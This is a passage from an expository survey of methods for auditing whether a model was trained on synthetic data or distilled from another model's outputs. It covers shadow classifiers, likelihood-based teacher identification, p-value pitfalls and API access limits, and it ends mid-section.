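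Tong and colleagues list a publicly downloadable tokenizer for Google's Gemini. Hayase and colleagues think Google made Gemma's tokenizer by truncating Gemini's, in which case their estimates for Gemma would also apply to the Gemini models of early 2024. Anthropic published the tokenizer for Claude 1 and 2 but not the one for Claude 3, so the evidence this method needs is unavailable for Claude 3.

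## Testing whether a model was trained on synthetic text

An auditor can ask whether a company trained its model on synthetic data, what share of the training data was synthetic, and which model produced it. Evidence on one of these questions is easily mistaken for evidence on another. A chatbot that writes like ChatGPT may have learned from ChatGPT's answers, but the resemblance doesn't show whether those answers made up 1% or 50% of its training data. To identify the source model, the auditor needs separate tests that compare the candidates.

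*Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces tests for whether a company used any synthetic text to train a small classifier or summariser.

### Confidence on generated text

Text generated by a language model has patterns of vocabulary and structure that human text lacks, and a classifier trained on generated text may learn to rely on them. Wu and colleagues therefore expected such a classifier to be more confident about generated text than one trained only on human text. Their test resembles the Threshold Test for gender ratios but uses confidence instead of accuracy.

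An auditor who suspects that a film website trained its review classifier on generated reviews would train ten shadow models on human reviews only, and ten on generated reviews or on mixtures of the two. Wu and colleagues call these reference classifiers. The auditor gives each one 200 new generated reviews and calculates its average confidence,

s = (1/n) Σ C(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where C(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability it gives to the intended label yᵢ of review xᵢ. The auditor reports synthetic training data if the website's classifier scores above the threshold τ that best separates the two groups.

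If the "human" reference classifiers averaged between 0.88 and 0.93 and the others between 0.94 and 0.98, the auditor might set τ at 0.935. A website classifier with an average of 0.96 would then count as trained on synthetic data.

An auditor who sees only labels, not probabilities, could compare accuracy instead of confidence. But the source model wrote each generated review to fit a label, so both kinds of classifier usually label it correctly. In preliminary trials with 200 generated queries, comparing accuracy gave the right verdict 76.5% of the time, and comparing confidence did so 87.0% of the time.

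Wu and colleagues tested classifiers that judged film reviews, sorted news articles by topic or detected spam. The generated text came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two smaller open models, Mistral-7B and ChatGLM3. In one scenario, the suspect classifiers were trained only on text from a single source model. In another, text from a single source model made up between 10% and 100% of the training data, and the rest was human text. The last scenario mixed human text with text from all four source models in random proportions. In every test, half of the classifiers had been trained only on human text, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

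The confidence test was right 86.8% of the time on average over the three scenarios. Training the 20 reference classifiers for a task cost less than two dollars.

The choice of queries matters a great deal once the training data are mixed. These are the average accuracies for classifiers built on DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model:

| Queries | Access needed | Only generated text | 10–100% generated text |
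|---|---|---|---|
| 200 human texts | Label probabilities | 93.2% | 67.5% |
| 200 generated texts | Label probabilities | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| 5 artificial inputs tuned by the auditor | Weights | 98.9% | 96.2% |

Human-written texts work well as test inputs when the suspect classifier was trained only on synthetic text, because its predictions on them are noticeably less confident. They are less useful when it was trained on a mixture, because it then classifies human text much as a classifier trained without synthetic text would.

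Wu and colleagues used weight access to run a meta-classifier on the full list of parameters, but it did little better than guessing. Access to the weights also lets an auditor feed the model arbitrary lists of numbers in place of those that normally represent tokens. The auditor adjusts these numbers until the two kinds of reference classifier respond as differently as possible, then trains a small network to tell the two kinds apart from their responses. This method requires about 100 reference classifiers. Its accuracy fell to 89.2% with random mixtures of text from all four source models.

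### Summarisers

A summariser returns text without probabilities, so the test uses only the text. The auditor gives the summariser 200 news articles and measures how closely its summaries match journalists' summaries of the same articles. A summariser trained on journalists' summaries should match them more closely than one trained on generated summaries. The auditor again sets the threshold with 20 reference models.

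The test was right 88.0% of the time on average when it used ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, its accuracy was 99.0% when all the training summaries came from one source model, but 78.0% when they were a random mixture from several.

This test could easily produce a false positive, because it measures how much a model's output differs from the writing of one particular group of people. If a company trained its summariser on summaries by its own editors, who prefer a different length or style, the output would also differ from the journalists' summaries, and the auditor would wrongly report synthetic data.

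### How much the accuracy figures prove

The confidence test was 86.8% accurate in the mixed-data experiments, barely lower than without human text mixed in, but this figure combines all shares of generated text from 10% to 100%. Each test covered 50 classifiers trained on human text and five for each of the ten shares, so missing every classifier with 10% or 20% generated text would have lowered accuracy by only ten percentage points. The test could therefore have failed completely at those shares and still reached 86.8%. Wu and colleagues suggest that even 10% generated text makes a classifier detectably more confident, but they give no accuracy for that share.

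The reported results also don't separate missed cases from false positives. If the two were equally common, the confidence test would wrongly flag about 13% of classifiers trained only on human text.

When the auditor generated reviews with a different source model than the company's, accuracy stayed about the same in most cases. Wu and colleagues attribute this to similarities between the models' writing, but still recommend using several source models. Taking the auditor's human reviews from Rotten Tomatoes when the company's came from IMDB, another film website, also made little difference. Both checks covered only film reviews, and all four source models date from 2023.

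A mismatch in training length could be more serious. In these experiments, the suspect and reference classifiers for each task went through their training data the same number of times. Classifiers often become more confident with longer training, so a company's classifier might cross the threshold because it was trained for longer, even if it was trained purely on human text.

### Why large language models are a different case

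Wu and colleagues excluded large language models as targets. They argue that companies often use smaller, cheaper models for tasks like these, and say they lacked the resources to train large reference models from scratch. They expect their methods to work on large language models too, but did not test this.

The classifiers and summarisers in these tests started from pretrained models released before ChatGPT, so their pretraining data contained practically no text by modern language models. A recent base model's pretraining data includes a great deal of it. Reference models built on such a base would therefore have been trained on generated text even if they were fine-tuned only on human text, which would probably shrink the difference the test relies on.

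An auditor also learns little from a yes-or-no answer about a model trained on recent web pages. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) states that any large collection of web pages must be presumed contaminated with synthetic text to an unknown degree. The auditor can therefore assume the answer is yes without running a test, and it is more useful to estimate how much of the training data was synthetic.

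### Estimating the share

No convincing method appears to exist yet for estimating what share of a large language model's training data is synthetic. Research on inferring any kind of data mixture from a closed model is still uncommon, according to the survey by Chen and colleagues. The closest methods estimate how much of the training data belongs to each subject or kind of text.

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, have a model write freely and sort the results with a classifier, like the earlier attempts to estimate pretraining shares from generated text. They then correct for the classifier's known mistakes. Suppose it recognises 90% of code as code but also mistakes 5% of prose for code. If it labels 22% of the model's texts as code, the true share π must satisfy

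0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.22,

which gives π = 20%. With six broad categories, the estimated and published mixtures of the first 7-billion-parameter Llama model overlapped by 95%.

The correction fails when two categories look alike. If the classifier gave the same label to 52% of the texts in one category and 48% in the other, the equation would become 0.52π + 0.48(1 − π), and an error of one point in the count would shift the estimate by 25 points. Luo and colleagues saw this when they tried to separate Common Crawl pages from C4, a filtered subset of those pages. The overlap for Llama fell from 95% to 42%.

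Their most relevant experiment for synthetic text tested for toxic text, another kind of unwanted training data. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch and replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the training text with toxic text. The estimates were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%, which would be accurate enough for many audits. They report no estimate for a model trained without toxic text, so it is unclear whether the method would correctly find none.

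An auditor can't test for synthetic text just by replacing "toxic" with "synthetic". The method sorts a model's output with a classifier trained on real documents, which assumes that the code a model writes looks like the code it learned from. But all of a model's output is AI-written, so a detector of AI text would probably label most of it as synthetic even if people had written all the training data. To correct for this, the auditor would need shadow models trained on known shares of synthetic text, which are affordable only for fine-tuning data. Luo and colleagues also warn that preference and instruction training can distort the mixture a model produces.

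With weight access, an auditor can compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, take sample texts from each category and calculate how each would push the model's parameters in training. They measure how well that push agrees with the direction in which fine-tuning actually moved them:

m = (−g · v) / ‖v‖,

where g is the gradient for the sample text (training moves the parameters against it) and v points towards the fine-tuned model. A category that made up much of the data should score higher. After calibration on models with known mixtures, the average error was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares. The categories were news topics, review ratings and similar labels. "Human" and "generated" could serve as categories in principle, but *WARP* includes no such test.

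Auditors can't work out the share of synthetic data in a model's training set from the damage it causes either. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) covers models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters trained on up to 50% synthetic data. For the same loss of quality, the larger models' training data could contain about twice the share of synthetic data. The same decline could therefore correspond to 15% in a small model and 30% in a large one, and companies often keep the size of their models secret.

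Resemblance to other models is no better as a measure. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise the answers of several chatbots, then had it attribute each answer from a chatbot it had never seen to one of them. It attributed most answers by Phi-4, which Microsoft trained on a lot of synthetic data, to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. But it also attributed 82.8% of the answers by xAI's Grok to ChatGPT. The classifier had to choose the closest match among the chatbots it knew, so that figure doesn't measure how much of Grok's training data came from ChatGPT. The same caution applies to the "degree of distillation" in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), which scores how similar a model's replies are to another's and whether it can be tricked into misstating its identity.

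### What counts as synthetic

Even a perfect method would need a definition of the share. Consider a company that trains a model on 1,000 documents:

| Origin | Documents |
|---|---|
| People wrote them without AI | 550 |
| People wrote them and edited them with an AI assistant | 200 |
| A model wrote them, and the company scraped them from the web unknowingly | 50 |
| People wrote them, and the company's own model rephrased them | 150 |
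| The company's own model wrote them from scratch | 50 |

The synthetic share is 5% if only the documents that the company's model wrote from scratch count as synthetic. It is 20% if the rephrased documents also count, 25% if the scraped ones do too, and 45% if any AI editing makes a document synthetic. The company could therefore report 5% and an auditor 45% even if they agreed on where every document came from. If the company had its model rephrase each of the 150 documents ten times and trained on all the versions, the 20% would become 66%, although the underlying facts would still come from the same human sources.

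The best definition of synthetic text depends on the auditor's concern. A rephrased article mostly keeps its human author's facts but has a model's wording, so it matters more to someone worried about uniform style than to someone worried about invented facts. Wu and colleagues counted such text as fully synthetic. Their source models rewrote human texts for the news, spam and summary tasks, and wrote new text only for the film reviews, using a title and plot outline. If only text written from scratch counted as synthetic, the news classifiers would have had no synthetic training data. Lawmakers who require companies to disclose synthetic data must also decide whether rephrased text counts.

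Even if a company opened its training data, auditors might not be able to tell whether it contained synthetic text, because a document's origin, unlike a patient's sex, is often impossible to see. Myakala and colleagues built a tool to screen text collections of unknown origin. It measures variety of vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much three small language models' predictability scores differ for each text. It then calculates how far the collection lies from a sample written before generative AI became widespread. The resulting score ranks collections by how contaminated they are but doesn't estimate the percentage of synthetic text. With a simple threshold, the tool flagged four times as many clean collections as intended. A more careful calibration brought the rate close to the target. The experiments were small and limited to English.

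### Whether a particular generator supplied the images

For images, researchers have studied the narrower question of whether a suspect model learned from one particular generator's pictures. In *Training Data Provenance Verification*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2025) developed a test for the owner of a text-to-image generator who suspects that someone used its pictures to train an image classifier. The owner generates one set of labelled pictures to train a shadow model and another to test both the shadow model and the suspect classifier. If the classifier also learned from this generator, it should do about as well as the shadow model.

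The owner splits the test pictures into batches and calculates

G = (average accuracy of the shadow model − average accuracy of the suspect) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the shadow model's accuracy from batch to batch. The test clears the suspect if G exceeds a critical value and otherwise declares it guilty. It needs only the suspect's labels.

This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the test treats a suspect model as trained on synthetic data unless it does significantly worse than the shadow model. Noise therefore makes a suspect harder to clear. With 5,000 test pictures in batches of 128, and a shadow model that is right 70% of the time, a suspect must be about 12 percentage points less accurate to be cleared. With batches of 16, accuracy varies more, and the required gap grows to about 40 points. A good classifier trained entirely on real photographs may never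 do that much worse than the shadow model, and so may never be cleared.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny pictures, the verdicts were right more than 99% of the time. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs and for which the test used batches of 16, accuracy fell to 78.6%. Only one in five suspects there had learned from the generator in question, so declaring every suspect innocent would have been right 80% of the time. The results differed widely between the four generators:

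| Generator | Guilty models caught | Models trained on real photographs but declared guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 64 of 64 | 47 of 64 |
| Latent Consistency Model | 2 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| PixArt-α | 64 of 64 | 32 of 64 |
| Stable Cascade | 59 of 64 | 32 of 64 |

When used to detect training on Stable Diffusion images, this test wrongly flagged almost three quarters of the models trained only on real photographs. The test also doesn't measure what share of the training data was generated. On CIFAR-10, it flagged every classifier trained on an even mix of real and generated pictures, just as it did those trained only on generated ones.

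A test on face recognition models gave a clearer result, though under easier conditions. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) trained 11 face recognition models, each on a different synthetic dataset. Such a model turns a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and learns to give different people dissimilar embeddings, so it should separate people best in the dataset it was trained on. The researchers measured each model's separation on all 11 synthetic datasets and seven real ones, and the true training set stood out every time. An auditor would need the embeddings, which a product that reports only "match" or "no match" doesn't reveal. The true training set was also always among the candidates, so the experiment doesn't show how often an auditor using this method would wrongly accuse a company whose training data was not on the list.

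Borsukiewicz and colleagues also tried to identify the real face photographs used to train the generator behind each synthetic dataset. They named a correct source in six of 11 cases. Always naming FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr, would have been correct in seven, because it had contributed to seven of the generators.

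## Identifying a teacher model from token probabilities

When a company trains its model on answers written by another company's model, the first model is called the student and the second the teacher. An auditor who suspects this usually has several possible teachers in mind, called the candidate pool. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat et al., 2026) presents a test that almost always picks the right teacher when the pool contains it. The test is much less reliable when the auditor doesn't know whether the pool contains a teacher, which is usually the case when one company accuses another.

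### The score

Because training raises the probability of text like the training text, a student should find new answers by its teacher more probable than it did before it learned from that teacher. To measure the change, the auditor needs a reference model, meaning a version or close relative of the student from before the suspected training. The test then works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 200 mathematics problems.
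2. Have every candidate teacher answer them.
3. Feed each answer to the student and record how probable it finds each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it.
4. Do the same with the reference model.
5. For each candidate, average the difference between student and reference. The candidate with the largest difference is the likeliest teacher.

If candidate T answers prompt xᵢ with a text yᵢ of Lᵢ tokens, its score over N prompts is

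score(T) = (1/N) Σ (1/Lᵢ) [log p_S(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log p_R(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where p_S is the probability under the student and p_R the probability under the reference model. The invented figures below are average log probabilities per token.

| Candidate | Student | Reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.60 | −0.62 | 0.02 |
| B | −0.90 | −1.20 | 0.30 |
| C | −0.80 | −0.85 | 0.05 |

The test identifies B as the teacher because the student gives B's tokens a typical probability of 41% (e to the power −0.90), compared with 30% under the reference model. The student gives A's tokens a higher typical probability, 55%, but the reference model gives them almost the same probability. A may simply write short, predictable sentences that any model would give a high probability. An auditor who looked only at the student's column would therefore choose A.

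The student's column on its own is called the raw likelihood, and it did worse than guessing in the experiments. It picked the right teacher for two of 19 students, while a random guess among four candidates is right 25% of the time. Rawat and colleagues also tried the reverse, scoring the student's answers under each candidate. One version was right for all seven students of Meta's Llama-3.3 and wrong for the other twelve, the same result as choosing Llama-3.3 every time.

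### Nineteen students with known teachers

Rawat and colleagues trained their own students, so they knew which teacher each one had. They fine-tuned four small open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, training each student on about 1,000 answers from a single teacher. The teachers were Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. Using two sets of prompts, mostly mathematical, they produced 24 students and kept the 19 that had become better at mathematics than the models they started from. The candidate pool contained the three teachers and Google's Gemma-3-27B.

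An auditor seldom knows which prompts a company sent to the teacher, so in their main experiment Rawat and colleagues tested each student with the prompt set they had not used to train it. Their reference model was the student before fine-tuning. The test identified the right teacher for all 19 students. It did so again with the training prompts, and with prompts that asked for computer code, although the students had learned from answers to mathematics problems.

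Very little training was enough to identify the teacher. The researchers saved a copy of one student after every 16 examples and tested each copy. After 16 examples the student had not changed, because training begins with a step size close to zero. After 32 examples, the right teacher ranked first for each of the three teachers, and it stayed first until the end of training.

If a rival's model ranks first, the company may therefore have used 32 of its answers or a million. However, the experiment doesn't show that 32 answers would be detectable among millions of other documents, because these students were trained only on the teacher's answers between the reference model and the test.

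Two changes to the set-up made the test fail. In one, the researchers gave Llama-3.3 detailed instructions that changed its style, trained four students on the resulting answers, and tested them with Llama-3.3's answers in its usual style. The test identified the teacher of only two of the four students, or three when the researchers first showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's own answers to imitate. A company that distils a rival's model may well use its own instructions, which an auditor would not know.

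The other change was to use a poorly matched reference model. For students built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the researchers replaced the reference with the base version of the same model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Accuracy stayed at 100% when Llama-3.3 was the teacher, but fell from 100% to 0% when gpt-oss was the teacher. The score now also included what the student had learned from Meta's instruction training, which may have pushed the student towards the style of Meta's larger models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older and larger model from the same family, worked perfectly as a reference. The auditor can therefore use a different model from the same family, but it should have gone through the same kinds of training as the student, apart from the suspected distillation.

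### Seven public models

The researchers then tested seven models that other people had trained. Six came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had fine-tuned models from Alibaba and Meta on answers from its own DeepSeek-R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. The seventh, s1.1-32B, came from academic researchers who had also used R1's answers. There were now ten candidate teachers, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and three of Anthropic's Claude models.

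R1 ranked first for all seven models with both sets of prompts. The exact training prompts and settings were unknown, so this was a more realistic test than the one on the 19 students. But because all seven had the same teacher, a method that always named R1 would have done just as well. The evidence that the method can tell teachers apart comes mainly from the 19 students.

The test depended on R1's reasoning text. When the researchers hid it and scored only R1's final answers, the test didn't pick R1 for any of the student models, while guessing among the ten candidates would have been right 10% of the time. An auditor with only the final answers would therefore have named the wrong company. On one prompt set, R1's responses averaged 5,086 words, of which only 284 were the final answer, so the students had learned mostly from reasoning. They had also learned to start with reasoning, so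 they may have assigned a lower probability than the reference model did to answers that skip it.

Makers of closed models often hide this reasoning. OpenAI gave o1's users only a summary, and according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the thinking that the company's API can return is also summarised. If the teacher's owner is the accuser, it can give the auditor the full text. But a company that distilled the model through the API would have seen only the summaries, so the auditor should then test with summaries too. Rawat and colleagues trained four students on o1's summaries and answers but used these students only for a separate test of o1's special characters.

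### Whether the pool contains a teacher

Choosing the candidate teacher with the highest score always produces an answer, even if the company trained its model entirely on text written by its own staff. *Knowledge Distillation Detection* (2025), which also tests students with published weights, counts it as an advantage of this multiple-choice approach that researchers need no absolute threshold. An auditor does need one, because the company may not have used a teacher model at all.

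Rawat and colleagues therefore added a rule that the auditor reports distillation only if the leading candidate's margin over the others reaches a threshold τ. They tested the rule on each student with both prompt sets, once with the true teacher in the candidate pool and once without it. In the half of cases without the teacher, the correct verdict was that no candidate was the teacher, so an auditor who always reported distillation would be right 50% of the time.

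| Models used to set the threshold | Models tested | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 students | The same 19 students | 65 of 76 (85.5%) |
| All 19 students | Seven public models | 15 of 28 (53.6%) |
| Students built on three of the base models | Students built on the fourth | 63 of 76 (82.9%) |
| Students of two of the teachers | Students of the third | 46 of 76 (60.5%) |
| Six of the public models | The seventh | 26 of 28 (92.9%) |

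The threshold that worked best on the 19 students, 0.067, was hardly better on the public models than always reporting distillation. A threshold fitted to DeepSeek's six models was 0.176, so 0.067 was too low for them, and most of its 13 errors were probably false alarms.

The low accuracy for unfamiliar teachers matters most for an audit. When the researchers removed the right teacher from the candidates, the test never picked a wrong one if they had set the threshold with other students of the same teacher. If they had set it without that teacher, the test picked a wrong candidate in five of 19 cases. That is a false positive rate of 26%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 51%.

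All five errors involved students of the two reasoning models, gpt-oss and Qwen. A student trained on gpt-oss's reasoning probably assigns higher probability to Qwen's reasoning too, so Qwen can take a clear lead when gpt-oss is removed from the candidates. Removing Llama-3.3, which writes no long reasoning, leaves much smaller margins. Rawat and colleagues suggest that including Llama-3.3's students in the calibration lowers the threshold enough for a substitute for a reasoning model to pass. They had only three teachers and consider this explanation suggestive.

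The same small margins made Llama-3.3 hard to detect. The test ranked it first for all seven of its students but reported distillation for only one. For the reasoning models, the test detected the teacher for all twelve students. A "not detected" verdict is therefore weak evidence that a company did not distill from a model without reasoning text.

With the threshold set on other public models, the test detected R1 as the teacher of six of the seven students and produced no false accusations when R1 was missing from the pool. It missed s1.1-32B because the rule required a large enough lead with both prompt sets, and R1 ranked first with both but had that lead with only one. With only seven cases, the actual rate of false accusations could still be as high as 35%, and the experiment included only students of R1.

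An auditor investigating training on Claude's answers, for example, would first need models known to have learned from Claude. The auditor could make some by fine-tuning small open models on a thousand of Claude's answers each. But the right threshold differed by a factor of almost three between the student models the researchers trained and DeepSeek's models, so a threshold set using the auditor's own small models may be wrong for a large commercial model.

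### What the p-values rule out

Rawat and colleagues also report p-values for the true teachers. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a stated assumption, the null hypothesis, is true. The p-values lie between 3.5 × 10⁻⁷¹ and 3.9 × 10⁻¹²¹ for the 19 students, and the smallest for the public models is 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The null hypothesis here is that each of the K candidates is equally likely to rank first on any prompt. If one candidate ranks first on all 200 prompts, the p-value is

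p = (1/K)²⁰⁰.

With four candidates this is 3.9 × 10⁻¹²¹, and with ten it is 10⁻²⁰⁰. The smallest p-values in the paper therefore correspond to a candidate that came first every time.

Suppose a company trained its model on answers by model D, which is missing from the pool, and D writes more like A than like B, C or E. A may still rank first on all 200 prompts, with a p-value of 3.9 × 10⁻¹²¹, even though the company never used it. The calculation correctly shows that the ranking isn't random, but not why A leads. With 400 prompts the p-value would shrink to about 10⁻²⁴¹, and A still wouldn't be the teacher. The chatbot example had the same flaw, with a narrow interval around a wrong share of women.

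For the yes-or-no question, Rawat and colleagues test a stricter null hypothesis, that the true margin is no larger than the threshold. This is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but the result is only as reliable as the threshold, and all five wrongly named substitutes had passed this test.

An auditor needs to know how often models resemble a teacher without having been trained on its outputs, and has to measure such models to find out. Chen and Du (2026) do this with shadow models in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*. They point out that existing methods give a score or a ranking but no limit on the false positive rate. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and all their other models started from Llama-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned 50 shadow models on the teacher's reasoning for 500 questions, and another 50 on the same questions with reference answers that did not come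 from the teacher.

For each question, the auditor compares how probable the suspect model finds the teacher's reasoning with the range of values among the two kinds of shadow model, and calculates a log-likelihood ratio. The sum Λ over all questions is the evidence for distillation. If k of the M independent models have a Λ at least as high as the suspect's, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(M + 1).

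With 50 independent models, the p-value can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, however closely the suspect resembles the teacher. A p-value of 0.001 would require 999 independent models. Rawat and colleagues can reach 10⁻¹²¹ because their test counts prompts, which are easy to add, while Chen and Du's counts independent models, each of which someone has to train.

A single question barely separated distilled models from independent ones, with an AUC of 0.67 at best. Adding up the results from all 500 questions separated them perfectly. The test also flagged every distilled model trained on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning, although the evidence was weaker.

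However, the comparison was easy because the independent models had learned only from reference answers, not from another model's reasoning. A company that legitimately trained on reasoning from an open model might look more like the distilled group than the independent one, and the p-value of 0.02 doesn't account for that possibility. Chen and Du also assume that the auditor knows some of the questions the suspect trained on, for instance from the teacher's API logs, and can train the shadow models in the same way as the suspect. They add that the cost of shadow models is an obstacle for the largest systems.

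### Special characters from o1

Rawat and colleagues noticed that o1's answers contain distinctive characters, such as particular bullets and mathematical symbols. They wrote each o1 answer in two forms. The Unicode form kept the characters as they were. The ASCII form replaced each special character with a code, so that a bullet became "\u2022". The wording was otherwise identical. If a model learned from o1's answers, the change to ASCII should make them less probable under the student relative to its reference model. The measure is

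Δ = loss(ASCII) − loss(Unicode),

where each loss is the student's average loss per token minus the reference model's.

The four students trained on o1's answers had gaps between 0.057 and 0.073, all with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. For comparison, the researchers tested nine models from Meta and Google that they didn't expect to have learned from o1. Three of these, all from Google's Gemma 3 family, also had statistically significant gaps:

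| Model | Δ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Four students of o1 | 0.057 to 0.073 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 0.037 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-3-27B, base | 0.007 | 0.0005 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | −0.073 | 1.00 |
| Five other controls | −0.008 to 0.002 | 0.28 or more |

An auditor who used the conventional significance threshold of 0.05 would have accused Google three times. Nobody outside Google can be sure that these accusations would be wrong, since o1's answers were circulating on the web before Gemma 3 appeared. But they show how easily a slight preference for certain characters can pass a significance test and look like a finding.

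Rawat and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap matters more than its p-value, and the smallest gap among o1's students is over 50% larger than the largest among the controls. However, Gemma-2-9B had a gap of −0.073, as large as that of any student of o1 but in the opposite direction. Ordinary changes between two generations of a model can evidently shift this measure by as much as training on o1 did. The researchers used only 100 prompts from a single set and call the test a cue that needs other evidence to support it.

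### QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss

The researchers also applied the ranking test to three models or model families whose teachers, if any, are unknown, and the character test to two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. They call this a preliminary exploration that can't support definite conclusions. Their validation covered only students with one teacher and a single final stage of fine-tuning. Commercial models may learn from several teachers at several stages, and the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

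The result for Alibaba's QwQ-32B is the clearest, because its reference model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was a good match. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first on both prompt sets, well ahead of the next candidate. Rawat and colleagues suggest that Alibaba may have used R1's answers after releasing the preview. The release dates are consistent with this, since the preview came out in November 2024, R1 in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March 2025. The same ranking could arise if Alibaba had used another reasoning model that writes like R1 and was not among the candidates.

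Among the candidate teachers for DeepSeek-R1, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. The reference model was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and much smaller model from the same company, so differences between the two models also reflect a great deal of other training. R1's gap on the character test was 0.94, about thirteen times the largest gap among the models known to have learned from o1. The test can't show whether R1 learned from far more o1 text than those models did, or whether much of the gap has nothing to do with o1, for example because R1 had seen more text with the same symbols than the reference model had.

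No suitable reference model exists for gpt-oss, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. They included the result mainly to show what happens without a good reference. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest and o1 ranked low. Changing the reference from GPT-2 XL to gpt-oss-20B reduced the character gap for gpt-oss-120B from 0.83 to 0.32.

Rawat and colleagues suggest that R1, a Chinese model, may rank first because it and gpt-oss share a teacher, rather than because OpenAI distilled R1. OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss on its own model, o1, and R1 may also carry traces of o1. The test couldn't identify o1 because OpenAI never published o1's full reasoning, and the auditor's copies of its answers contain only summaries. An auditor who overlooked this would report R1 as the teacher with an extremely small p-value.

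The researchers do not establish which model the test would identify if one model writes the answers and another rewrites them before training. It might identify the original author, the rewriter or neither.

### What closed models would have to provide

All of these tests used students whose weights are public. To test a closed model, an auditor would need access to the probabilities that both the current model and a clean earlier version assign to supplied texts, in this case the teachers' answers.

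OpenAI once offered the service this method needs, which is returning token probabilities for a prompt. OpenAI's *Create completion* describes an older endpoint with an "echo" option that returns the prompt along with the answer, and another option that adds token probabilities. It names three models: gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002. OpenAI had already stopped returning prompt probabilities for the first, and its *Deprecations* gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three. OpenAI's chat models reject the "echo" option, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many companies' models.

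The newest models often return no token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them unless they switch reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow. Some other GPT-6 models do allow it, but the probabilities they return are for the text they generate. Anthropic has never offered token probabilities for Claude, and its interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for them.

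A developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer returned token probabilities, and was told that this was intended for all 3.X models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). Even the withdrawn feature would not have been enough for this test, because *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) describes probabilities only for the tokens that Gemini chose and their top alternatives.

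Chen and Du also measure how often the suspect model's most likely next token matches the one in the teacher's text, which doesn't require probabilities. Through an ordinary API, an auditor would have to request one token at a time, each time supplying the teacher's text up to that point as the start of the suspect's answer. A 5,000-word chain of reasoning would take several thousand queries, and the API would have to accept partly written answers.

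Earlier versions are easier to find until they are removed. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5 and o3 from its API on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. An auditor can save a possible teacher's answers before the model is removed and use them to test students later. Saving a reference model's answers doesn't help, because the reference model has to score other models' texts during the test.

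The earlier version must also not have been trained on the teacher's answers. Suppose the company in the numerical example had already trained the earlier version on B's answers, so that its average log probability for B's text was −0.92 instead of −1.20. B's score would fall from 0.30 to 0.02, and C, with a score of 0.05, would appear to be the most likely teacher. Only the company knows when it began to use another model's answers, so an auditor should test several earlier versions if they still exist.

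A willing company could run the scoring itself. The auditor would send the candidates' answers, and the company would return two scores for each, one from the current model and one from the earlier version, without revealing weights or training data. But the auditor would have to trust that the scores came from the right models, and a company that had distilled a rival's model would have a strong reason to send false ones.

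## Identifying a teacher model from text alone

Anyone with an account could run a text-only distillation test on a closed model, because it would not need token probabilities. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, each on the output of one of five open models, and then tried to identify each copy's teacher. Comparing the copy's wording with each teacher's was barely better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.52. Choosing the teacher that assigned the highest probability to the copy's text was also unreliable.

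Grammar was more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues took the 50 most common patterns of four parts of speech, such as determiner, noun, verb, pronoun ("The model solved it"). They recorded which patterns each text contained and trained a simple classifier to predict the teacher from them. On the students' texts, it was right 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier that used words and short phrases was right 44% to 68% of the time.

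Wadhwa and colleagues call the practical implications of these accuracies "a bit unclear". The accuracies are for single texts, but an auditor can collect hundreds. If the errors were random, the most frequent prediction over 200 texts would almost certainly be right. But if a student's style consistently resembles that of a model other than its teacher, collecting more texts won't correct the error. The classifier must also choose one of the five teachers, even for a student that learned from none of them.

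### How SCOUT compares grammar

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, developed the idea into a test called SCOUT, which can also return no verdict. It works as follows:

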